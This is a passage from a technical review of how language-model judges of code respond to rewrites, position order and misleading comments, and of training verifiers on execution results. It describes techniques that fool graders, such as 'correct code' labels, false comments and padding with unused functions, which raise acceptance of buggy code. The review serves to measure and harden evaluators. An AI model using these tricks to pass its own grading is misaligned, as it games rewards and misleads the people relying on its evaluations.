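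The fall is odd, though, because GPT was tested only with the right answer in first place, where the note should have helped. The researchers left out the opposite order to save money. The note did raise accuracy on code repair, from 82.93% to 86.27%, but without results for the opposite order, we can't tell whether such gains came from better judgement or a stronger preference for the first answer. The Qwen results make the second explanation quite plausible.

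Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44.37% of inputs, often because its output reached the length limit. They excluded missing verdicts when calculating accuracy, so the model's accuracy figure covers fewer than half of the cases. How a study treats missing verdicts can change its results considerably. In one comparison in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, counting every malformed answer as a flip raised the estimated effect to 26.6%.

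A judge's confidence can also change while its verdict stays the same. Zhao and colleagues examined two pairs with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. On the easy pair, with the right answer second, the note about tone reduced the probability of choosing correctly from 0.977 to 0.594. The flip rate would not record this because the choice was still right, though a slightly larger drop might have changed it. On the hard pair, with the right answer first, the same note raised the probability from 0.012 to 0.707 and changed the choice. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to record scores where a grader provides them.

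The Qwen judges have only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to how the best current models behave. Testing both orders and repeating runs is worthwhile whatever the size of the effect.

### Why isn't invariance enough?

A grader that accepts everything never changes its verdict, so it is perfectly invariant. So is one that rejects everything. To tell them apart from a good grader, a test must also include changes that *should* alter the verdict, which is the purpose of mutations:

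| Grader | Flip rate after rewrites | Correct programs accepted | Mutated programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal grader | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The repaired `largest` function, which starts from `numbers[0]`, shows why both kinds of change are needed. Renaming its variables alters several lines but doesn't affect its behaviour, while changing `numbers[0]` back to `0` alters one expression and restores the bug. A grader that reacts to the amount of changed text would get both cases wrong.

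Making a grader more invariant can make it less sensitive, because it becomes invariant by ignoring differences between programs, and those can include mutations. For example, a grader that replaced every variable name with the same blank would be unaffected by renaming, but it couldn't distinguish `return best` from `return n`, which returns the last number in the list instead of the largest. A good test suite avoids this trade-off because it is unaffected by renaming but still catches the wrong variable.

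*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* tests GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo on altered versions of 332 correct functions that both models had accepted. For each function, the researchers made a mutant with an automatic tool and a rewritten version by hand. GPT-4-turbo accepted 79% of the rewritten Java functions and 64% of the Python ones, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 54% and 46%. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python.

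The judge rejected 97% of the mutants, but it also rejected 36% of the harmless Python rewrites, so it would probably have rejected some of the mutants without noticing the bug. Some of the rejections of harmless rewrites may be ordinary variation between runs, because the judge had accepted each original once and the researchers didn't ask about the originals again. The gap between the Python and Java results is also hard to interpret, because loop conversions made up 25% of the Java rewrites but only 3% of the Python ones.

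Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, found a different pattern on HumanEval-X, a set of short programming problems in several languages. They compared judges that assign a quality score with a simpler signal, the probability a model gives to the program's text when it has read the task. For a program c made of tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, and a task q, its logarithm is

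log P(c | q) = Σ log P(cₜ | q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on model-written programs but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally mutated copies. Log-probability consistently separated the original solutions from the mutants, though it did worse than the judges on the model-written programs.

A plausible reason is that a small mutation puts an unexpected token in familiar code, which lowers the probability there whether or not the model could explain the bug. A judge giving an overall score may rate the original and the mutant alike because both look nearly perfect. However, renaming `best` to `kqz` also adds unexpected tokens, so it would probably lower the log-probability too. Separating originals from mutants is therefore evidence of sensitivity only. Scoring a harmless rewrite of each original would show how much of the separation comes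 from unfamiliar text.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether judges notice small bugs. Some of the difference may be because they used different prompts, and because one used verdicts while the other used scores. A judge's performance on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to mutants.

A grader that detects deliberately inserted faults may still miss naturally occurring ones. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a signal of correctness in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. The study used 20 kinds of mutation, such as changing `+` to `-` or deleting a statement, to build pairs of programs that differed only in one fault. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external libraries, a signal learned from these pairs told the correct program from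 the faulty one with high accuracy, but it did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. Real wrong answers differ from right ones in many ways besides the fault, so a robustness test needs both mutants (programs with an inserted fault) and naturally occurring mistakes.

### Judges that reject correct code

A grader's ordinary errors affect how its robustness figures should be read. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 1,400 Python programs, with one correct and one buggy version for each task, and calculated two error rates:

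false rejection rate = correct programs rejected / all correct programs

false acceptance rate = incorrect programs accepted / all incorrect programs

The study used three prompts. The shortest called only for a verdict on whether the code met the requirement, the next also called for an explanation, and the longest called for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

Longer prompts mostly made GPT-4o reject more programs. On MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, it rejected 35.9% of correct programs with the shortest prompt and 87.9% with the longest, while its acceptance rate for buggy programs fell from 3.7% to nearly zero. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and buggy programs, which measures how well it told them apart, shrank from about 60 percentage points to about 12. A test that contained only buggy programs would have shown an improvement, because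 it would have missed the rise in rejections of correct programs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the same direction on HumanEval, but by much less. Its false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and its false acceptances fell from 2.44% to 0.61%. Mistral Small did the opposite when asked for an explanation, rejecting fewer correct HumanEval programs and accepting more buggy ones.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave in 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the mistake. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so fair comments on quality don't explain most of these rejections. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some may reflect another reasonable reading of a vague task.

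They also tried to reduce false rejections. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, and overturned the rejection if the original passed. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate with the longest prompt from 54.8% to 16.3%. False acceptances rose slightly for most models because some buggy programs also passed the tests. However, the method needs tests, and people often use model judges because they have no tests.

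Stronger models are now available, and the rates may well be lower today. A judge that rejects 88% of correct programs under a strict prompt accepts few that a rewrite could make it reject, so its flip rate on correct code may be low for that reason alone. Reports of flip rates should therefore include the two ordinary error rates, measured with the same prompt.

### A sound protocol

Measuring robustness first requires validating the rewrites with the rules and checks from the previous section. The mutations need checking too, since some don't change behaviour. In `largest`, replacing `>` with `>=` makes no difference for any list of integers, so a grader is right to treat both versions alike. Language models don't reliably spot such cases. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) traced 37 of their errors to subtle programming-language rules, mainly for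 operators such as `--` that change a variable while returning a value. Confirming that a mutation changes behaviour is easier than proving equivalence, because one input that produces a wrong answer is enough.

Each correct program should appear in four versions: original, rewritten, mutated to contain a bug, and both mutated and rewritten. The grader should accept the first two and reject the others. The last version tests whether a rewrite can hide a bug, which is more dangerous than making good code look bad. Reading a sample of the changed verdicts can also show whether the failures are real or are mistakes by the scoring software. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* inspected 30 results that had gone from right to wrong for this purpose.

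Evaluators should keep some rewrite families out of both the grader's training and any adjustment of its prompt. Otherwise, a good result may only show that the grader has learned a particular list of edits. It is hard to guess which families matter. In the hardware study, both models failed most often after a rewrite that only added parentheses, which should have made the code clearer.

The statistics should be paired, comparing each program with its own rewritten version. McNemar's test checks for a change in accuracy using only the verdicts that changed between right and wrong. Suppose that among 200 programs, 15 right verdicts become wrong and 5 wrong ones become right. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 55 and 45 instead, accuracy would fall by the same 5 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about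 37% of the time. The test does not measure the flip rate, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Interpreting that rate requires repeated runs on unchanged code.

Verdicts on rewritten versions of the same program are not independent. If 100 programs have 20 versions each, the 2,000 verdicts still come from only 100 programs. The hardware study accounted for this with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples programs at random with replacement, keeps each program's results together, and recalculates the figure being estimated. The spread of the recalculated figures gives the confidence interval.

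A study should search for the worst rewrite of each program as well as report the average result across rewrites. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting how many queries a method uses and how much of the code it changes, since both affect how hard a failure was to find. If a grader's scores vary between runs, a long search will find some failures by chance. The study should therefore grade both the original and the chosen rewrite again for each failure. It should also run a control search that resubmits the unchanged program the same number of times, to show how many failures came from the rewrites rather than chance.

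## How much do rewrites move the verdicts of language-model judges?

In experiments by Moon and colleagues, comments changed judges' verdicts much more than edits to the code itself did. Comments that misdescribed a program cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java code by 26.7 percentage points. Replacing variable names with random letters had a smaller effect and mostly made judges more likely to accept code, including code with bugs. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed.

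### Six edits to 2,000 programs

The programs came from CodeNet, a public archive of contest entries. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers chose 200 beginner-level problems and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The incorrect solutions compiled but gave wrong answers, so a judge had to find a fault in the logic. The researchers removed all existing comments before making their edits.

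Four of the six edits added comments. One labelled the program "correct code", one credited it to an expert, one attributed it to a beginner, and one misdescribed what the code did. Of the other two edits, one renamed the variables to random 24-letter strings and the other inserted a function that was never called.

The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each read the task and the program, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Averaging the published results over all six judges and five languages gives these changes in the share of programs accepted, in percentage points:

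| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" comment | +17.0 | +15.5 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Random 24-letter names | +1.7 | +4.9 |
| One unused function | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Comment attributing the code to a beginner | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| Comments misdescribing the code | −21.2 | −9.5 |

The misdescriptions affected the verdicts most. In one published example, a correct program calculates how long a crowd needs to travel through six cities, which depends on the vehicle with the smallest capacity. A false comment described this smallest capacity as the train's capacity. The judge accepted the program without the comments but rejected it with them, repeating the misinformation in its reasoning.

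The "correct code" label raised the false acceptance rate of every judge in every language. On Python, GPT-4o's rate rose from 36.9% to 49.0%, and the larger Llama's from 16.5% to 41.9%. Comments attributing the code to an expert had almost no effect on average, although many of them also said the code was correct. One possible reason is that the prompt told the judge to finish with the word "correct" or "incorrect", so the short label may have primed the answer in a way that the expert comments did not. Asking for "accept" or "reject" instead would test this, but Moon and colleagues didn't try it.

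Each judge's accuracy in each language is based on 200 programs, so chance alone could move it by about three points. The average effects of the expert comment and the single unused function are too small to support much of a conclusion. The effects of the "correct code" label and the misdescriptions are far larger and appear in almost all cases.

### More lenient, or worse at finding bugs?

A comment can make a judge more lenient without making it worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. The "correct code" label raised acceptance of correct and incorrect programs by similar amounts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Python, overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%. Without the label, that judge rejected more than a third of correct programs, and the label offset some of this excessive strictness.

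False acceptances rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, so this is not an improvement. The harm depends on who adds the label. If every candidate in a Best-of-N selection has it, the ranking may barely change, but a single labeled candidate gains an unearned advantage.

The misdescriptions made judges stricter and worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs shrank by nearly 12 points on average. Renaming the variables shrank it by about three.

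### Do judges mistake long code for good code?

Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long variable names as a sign of sophistication. They tested name length on Gemini 2.0 Flash by replacing the variable names in Python programs with random names of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made the judge stricter. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs, and the effect grew with length. Losing the meaning of the original names can't fully explain this leniency, because the one-letter names were just as meaningless but made the judge stricter.

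But long random strings are also hard to keep track of, and a judge that can't follow the logic may miss a fault and accept the program by default. The averages in the table fit this explanation better. Renaming raised acceptance of incorrect programs almost three times as much as acceptance of correct ones, which suggests that judges were missing bugs. If judges had favored programs because of the names, they should have accepted more programs of both kinds, much as they did with the "correct code" label. The paper's examples also support this explanation, but only weakly, because there is just one for each rewrite. With a "correct code" label, the judge reasoned soundly and then gave a verdict that contradicted its reasoning, but with random names the reasoning itself was wrong.

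The researchers also added up to eight unused functions to each Python program and gave the results to Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Unused functions | Average length of incorrect programs (characters) | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 79.67% | 63.50% |
| 1 | 576 | 81.57% | 56.81% |
| 2 | 615 | 82.83% | 60.33% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 85.00% | 49.75% |
| 6 | 1,501 | 88.17% | 44.89% |
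| 8 | 1,975 | 89.33% | 46.65% |

The judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs when each contained eight unused functions. Moon and colleagues connect this to length bias, a tendency of language models to prefer longer answers, but acknowledge that their experiment can't separate length from content. The added functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so they also increased the amount of competent code and made the bug a smaller part of the program. Padding programs to the same length with neutral text, or with unused functions that contain bugs, would help separate these explanations.

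The results for adding a single function suggest that length alone doesn't make judges more lenient. One function lengthened the average Python program by about 64% and the average Java program by about 22%, so if length made judges lenient, acceptance should have risen more for Python. Instead, five of the six judges accepted fewer correct Python programs, while only two accepted fewer correct Java programs. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the Java functions were longer in absolute terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only judge that accepted more correct programs in all five languages with one added function, so the eight-function result may not carry over to the other judges.

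### Does a larger judge do better?

Moon and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust and may even be less so. Their main evidence is that the misdescriptions changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

These figures make the small models look more robust than they are. The smaller Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs before the rewrites, so its accuracy on them couldn't fall by more than 12 points. It fell to 2%, a loss of about five sixths of its correct acceptances. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 60.5%, a larger drop in points but a loss of less than a third of its correct acceptances.

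The same problem affects a comparison of two versions of Code Llama, an older model specialised for code. The average change on Python was about 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 19 points for the 34-billion-parameter version. But the smaller version had accepted 95% of correct programs and 89% of incorrect ones before any edit, so comments praising the code could hardly make it more lenient. With the "correct code" label, the larger version accepted every correct program and 98% of the incorrect ones. The evidence supports the claim that size alone doesn't protect a judge, but not the claim that larger judges are easier to mislead.

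### Asking the judge to write tests first

A judge that works through concrete inputs might pay less attention to comments. To test this, Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases for each task, then judge the Python programs by reasoning through those cases. The model never ran the code, so it had to predict both the expected outputs and the programs' outputs.

The method helped most with the misdescriptions, which reduced accuracy on correct programs by 10.8 points under the original prompt and 3.3 points under the new one. The method did much less against comments asserting correctness. The "correct code" label still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, down from 11.7.

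The new prompt also lowered the judge's overall accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.75%, mainly because rejections of correct code rose from 20.3% to 36.2%. Jin and Chen saw a similar shift in GPT-4o when their prompts asked for more analysis, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was less prone to it.

Bad test cases may explain some of the extra rejections, because a judge that predicts the wrong output for a test will reject a program that produces the right one. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right test case over a wrong one 53.3% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. It may have done better on Moon and colleagues' beginner tasks, which were easier.

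### Judges that reason for longer

None of the judges discussed so far was trained to reason at length before answering. Jiang and colleagues compared 26 judges, including many with such training, on pairs of answers with one right and one wrong. On code generation, where guessing would score 50%, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.3%, both without it. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 82.0% and 79.2%. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, scored 71.2%, well above some 70-billion-parameter judges trained specifically for the task.

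This matters for robustness because a judge that can't work out whether code is correct has little to rely on except surface clues. Better judges might therefore be harder to mislead. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the code, and found that all the models were sensitive to variable names and misleading comments. They were also sensitive to the order of the answers. Reasoning at length hasn't removed the problem, though it may have made it smaller.

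Changing only the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points in the 2025 version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer the second answer on all three of the benchmark's tasks, while Qwen3-32B did better when the right answer came first in code generation and when it came second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

A judge's preference for one position is especially harmful in Best-of-N, where the correct program has to win several comparisons. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. But on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, they scored 29.9% and 37.2% in a five-candidate test that counted a success only when the judge preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger preference for one position.

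Scoring each program separately avoids the order problem but produces many ties. When ten judges rated programs from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of pairs tied, depending on the judge. In those pairs, a rewrite that changed one program's score by one point would decide the winner.

### Does it matter which model wrote the code?

The judges' accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the programs. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, correctly judged 88.2% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 61.3% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained to be a judge, scored about 57% on both. Jiang and colleagues think coding style or formatting may influence the judges.

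That is plausible, but the programs differed in more than style. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, and the pairs didn't all come from the same problems. The researchers adjusted for the overall difficulty of each model's programs, but some judges may be better at finding certain kinds of bug. A cleaner test would be to rewrite one model's programs in another's style without changing their behaviour, and give both versions to the same judge.

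Jiang and colleagues made one controlled change, removing the comments from both answers in each pair. Average accuracy across 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. They call the decline significant, but it is small, and Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.3%. Comments that a model wrote to explain its own code seem to matter much less than deliberately false comments.

### When added comments changed nothing

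The main contrary evidence comes from Faros AI's *The effort halo*, which tests the judge in a product that compares coding models on a customer's past work. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its judge is hard to fool, although it also reports a bias that makes the product look less precise.

In this system, one model studies the codebase and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct change must do. A second model scores each change against the checklist, from 0 to 1, without running the code. The company took changes that had failed their tests and edited only the comments. Adding neutral comments, including some that repeated the task's wording, lowered the average score by 0.009. Adding comments that claimed the work was correct and complete raised it by 0.003, and removing the original comments lowered it by 0.006. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable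 from zero.

The company also added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed changes in Python. The average score fell by 0.05 in Python, 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript, and 0.03 in Go. This was a surprise, because models whose failed work received unexpectedly high scores also tended to write more logging and error handling.

The judge may have been right to lower the scores. Most of the drop came from checklist items about staying within the scope of the task, and unrequested logging is a fair reason to lose marks on them. Logging and error handling can also change what a program does, so not all of these additions were rewrites in the strict sense.

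Faros AI's result for comments claiming correctness does conflict with Moon and colleagues' result for the "correct code" label. The checklist may be responsible, since it makes the judge consider each requirement instead of giving one overall verdict. The judge may also be a stronger model, but Faros AI doesn't name it. Running both kinds of prompt on the same judge and programs would show how much the checklist helps. Faros AI didn't test comments that misdescribe the code, which were the most damaging edit in the earlier study, so its results don't show whether the judge would resist them.

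Style in general also affected the company's judge. Among changes that passed none of their tests, some models' work consistently scored higher than others', and the order didn't match the models' success rates. Scores also differed by *harness*, the software that lets a model work on a codebase. Failed changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another.

Faros AI attributes such differences to overall coding style, but says it inferred this by ruling out other explanations. The harness comparison doesn't isolate style, because a different harness can lead the same model to a different solution, and one failed solution may be closer to working than another. Whatever the cause, the company now treats score differences of less than 0.07 as ties, because its judge can't reliably rank models that close together. It found no sign that the bias affected its choice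 among several attempts at the same task.

### The judges of late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of Moon and colleagues' six edits on the much stronger models now available. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it concerns ordinary mistakes. In that study, three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed 90 changes that AI agents wrote for Django, a web framework. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. Two of the researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers.

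All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. The models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews.

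Those false acceptance rates may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. But if the rates are even roughly right, current reviewers often accept bad changes that have no misleading comments. A robustness test on these models should therefore include plenty of bad changes that the reviewer rejects at first, because those are the only ones a rewrite could turn into false acceptances.

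### When the judge is asked which code is better

Many judges compare programs for overall quality, where names and comments legitimately matter. The question is then whether judges give them the same weight as people do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with developers' own choices between two AI answers. It used about 500 pairs from each of three settings: automatic code completion, edits made on request, and chat.

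Even on pairs where a judge made the same choice after the order was reversed, the best judge agreed with developers only 68% of the time on completions, 56% on edits and 67% on chat. People also disagree with each other. In a check on 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of other people matched the original developer's 83% of the time on completions, 67% on edits and 70% on chat.

To see where the judges differed, the researchers built a list of criteria for each setting, such as clarity and error handling. For each pair, a language model recorded whether answer A or answer B did better on criterion i, with sᵢ = −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for a tie. They then fitted a model of roughly this form to the developers' choices, and another to each judge's:

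P(B preferred) = σ(Σ βᵢ sᵢ)

The weight βᵢ measures how strongly a criterion predicts the choice a judge or developer makes. The judges as a group differed significantly from developers on eight criteria. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. In completions and edits, they gave less weight than developers did to explicit, clear code. In completions, they also gave more weight to whether the code worked logically, which would be desirable in a grader of correctness.

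These weights describe correlations, and a language model scored the criteria, so its preferences may have affected the weights. They still suggest how a harmless rewrite could affect people and judges differently. In one pair, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than that day's. One answer set the first day's result explicitly, while the other computed it in the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges whose choice didn't depend on the order of the answers preferred the other.

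## Does training on execution results make a verifier robust?

Training on execution results can make a verifier robust, but the best evidence covers only misleading comments on contest programs, and only a fairly large verifier allowed to reason at length handled them well. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of three sizes on test results, then added comments that praised wrong programs or criticized correct ones. Their best verifier picked the correct program from 88.0% of the original lists of candidates and 83.7% of the altered lists. Their smallest verifier, when allowed only short reasoning, did no better than chance on the altered lists.

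Training on execution results may make a verifier robust to misleading comments. The labels come from running the programs, so comments can't influence them, and a verifier that relies on comments loses reward whenever one is wrong. But if false comments are rare in the training data, the verifier can still rely on comments as much after training as it did before.

### From test results to a reward

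The researchers took 4,903 contest problems, each with about 25 test cases. Eight open models, a weaker and a stronger one from each of four families, wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers ran these solutions and grouped them into lists of two to five programs with different pass rates, including exactly one program that passed every test. The training set has 50,000 of these lists. It uses only programs written by the weaker models, and its incorrect programs pass at most half of their tests.

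During training, the verifier reads a problem and a list, reasons about them, and names one program without running anything. It does this 16 times per list. A response earns a reward r of 1 if it names the fully correct program and 0 otherwise. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each response with the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the list provides no training signal.

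The reward is only as accurate as the tests, so the researchers dropped problems whose tests misjudged more than 10% of either the known correct solutions or the known incorrect ones.

### What did the altered lists contain?

The study has four test sets, all with problems that were absent from training:

| Test set | Authors of the programs | Tests passed by wrong programs | Misleading comment |
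|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Weaker models | Up to 50% | No |
| Stronger authors | Stronger models | Up to 50% | No |
| Near-correct | Weaker models | 70–90% | No |
| Altered | Weaker models | Up to 50% | Yes |

The altered set has 18,000 lists, six versions of each of the 3,000 ordinary ones. Each set has equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five programs, so a random pick is right (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.1% of the time.

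Three of the alterations favour the wrong programs by adding a claim that an experienced developer wrote the code, that it is the competition's reference solution, or that it is correct. The other three count against the correct program by crediting it to a junior developer, calling it incorrect, or describing an error that isn't there.

The researchers chose these six from twelve candidates, most of them based on earlier studies of prompted judges. They showed untrained reasoning models pairs of programs with and without each alteration, and calculated

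bias influence ratio = switches to the wrong program / all switches

A ratio of 0.5 means that the model switched equally often in both directions. The researchers kept six alterations, which had average ratios between 0.63 and 0.76. The comment calling correct code incorrect scored highest. Renaming scored 0.56, minification 0.51 and adding unreachable code 0.44, so the researchers dropped all three. The altered set therefore tests only comments, not edits to the code itself.

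The ratio measures the direction of the switches, not how many there were, so the low ratios don't show that renaming and minification are harmless. If minification changed 40% of a model's choices, half in each direction, its ratio would be 0.5 and its flip rate 40%.

### Long reasoning helped, but only with enough room

Each verifier had a limit on response length during training, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). "4k" below means 4,096 tokens and "16k" means 16,384. The "short analysis" verifiers started from ordinary chat models, while the others started from models that already reasoned at length. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the last column uses unrounded figures.

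| Verifier | Ordinary lists | Altered lists | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, short analysis, 4k | 38.8% | 31.0% | 7.8 |
| 1.5B, long reasoning, 4k | 42.7% | 31.2% | 11.6 |
| 1.5B, long reasoning, 16k | 49.6% | 41.0% | 8.6 |
| 7B, short analysis, 4k | 57.7% | 52.2% | 5.5 |
| 7B, long reasoning, 4k | 59.5% | 44.0% | 15.5 |
| 7B, long reasoning, 16k | 74.8% | 65.0% | 9.8 |
| 14B, short analysis, 4k | 63.5% | 54.2% | 9.2 |
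| 14B, long reasoning, 4k | 73.2% | 58.1% | 15.1 |
| 14B, long reasoning, 16k | 88.0% | 83.7% | 4.4 |

Raising the 14B verifier's limit from 4k to 16k added about 15 points on ordinary lists and 26 on altered ones. The two smaller verifiers also improved, but the comments still lowered their scores by 9 or 10 points at the higher limit.

A tendency to reason at length did not protect the verifier by itself. With the 4k-token limit, the 7B reasoning verifier was slightly better than the short-analysis one on ordinary lists but 8 points worse on altered ones. The limit leaves about 800 tokens for each of the five programs, so the verifier may run out of tokens to trace the code and rely on the comments instead, though the researchers didn't test this. The different starting models may also explain some of the gap.

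The 1.5B verifier with a 4k limit scored 31.2% on altered lists, just under the 32.1% expected from random choice. Almost all of its responses contained a valid answer, so unfinished reasoning explains little of the low score. The altered lists cover only 456 problems and the gap is less than one percentage point, so it is safer to say the verifier did no better than chance.

The best verifier's 83.7% is an average over six comments. Its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from about 2%, if every mistake fell on a different list, to about 84%, if its mistakes always fell on the same lists. The comments also came from a fixed set, and nobody searched for the wording that would mislead this verifier most.

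### What do on-policy training and negative examples add?

In on-policy training, the verifier learns from responses its current version has just produced. The researchers compared this with two methods that need less computation. One updated the verifier four times on each batch of responses before collecting a new batch. The other, DPO, used a fixed set of right and wrong responses that several models had written in advance.

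Negative examples here are the verifier's own wrong responses. (The wrong programs stay in the lists whatever the method.) To measure what negative examples contribute, the researchers trained a version that learned from up to five right responses per list and discarded the wrong ones. These are the results at 14B:

| Training method | Ordinary | Altered | Near-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 16k | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |
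| Four updates per batch | 83.8% | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| Fixed stock of responses | 82.6% | 71.1% | 67.6% |
| No negative examples | 75.6% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

Training on a fixed stock lowered the score by 5.5 points on ordinary lists and 12.6 on altered ones. Leaving out negative examples lowered it by 12.5 and 21.6 points, respectively. Comparing these methods on ordinary lists alone would miss about half of the full method's benefit. A likely reason is that on-policy training keeps finding and penalising the verifier's current mistakes, whereas a fixed stock contains other models' mistakes.

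Training without negative examples was also unstable. At the larger sizes, the reward stopped rising and sometimes fell. The 14B verifier was first trained on every right response, which gave easy lists too much weight, and it averaged 51.2% over the four test sets. The cap of five raised this average to 67.2%.

The 1.5B version trained on a fixed stock scored 19.4% on altered lists, far below chance. This is weak evidence about comments, because only 43% of its responses contained a readable answer and the scoring counts the rest as wrong.

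The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Olmo3-7B, a model from another family. The full method was again the most accurate, scoring 86.2% on ordinary lists and 76.2% on altered ones. The version without negative examples fell less, from 77.3% to 71.3%. Negative examples improved accuracy in both families, but they helped more on altered lists than on ordinary ones in only one family. The study didn't repeat its training runs with different random seeds, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

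Training a 14B model cost $36.99 per step with the full method and $7.09 with the fixed stock. Venkatkrishna and colleagues think the extra cost is worth it only if the verifier will meet misleading comments or programs written by stronger models.

They also tried a more direct way to teach a verifier to ignore misleading comments, which was to put them in the training data. About a quarter of the lists in this mixture had comments, placed at random so they gave no clue to the answer. A 1.5B verifier trained with the full method on the mixture scored 34.1% on altered lists. A verifier of the same size trained on ordinary data scored 31.2% with the 4k limit and 41.0% with the 16k limit. The paper doesn't say which limit was used with the mixture, but it describes the gains as small.

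### Does it help to ask several times?

A verifier can also answer the same question several times and go with its most common choice. For a 7B verifier choosing between two programs, using eight responses instead of one raised accuracy from 80.0% to 83.0%. On pairs from RunBugRun, a separate collection of correct and buggy programs, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.6%. The short-analysis verifiers gained almost nothing. A verifier trained without negative examples was still less accurate with eight responses than the fully trained one was with a single response.

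Taking the majority of repeated responses reduces random errors, but a misleading comment may push every response the same way. If each response about a pair is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine will be right 73% of the time. If a comment lowers the 60% to 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single response.

### Near-correct code

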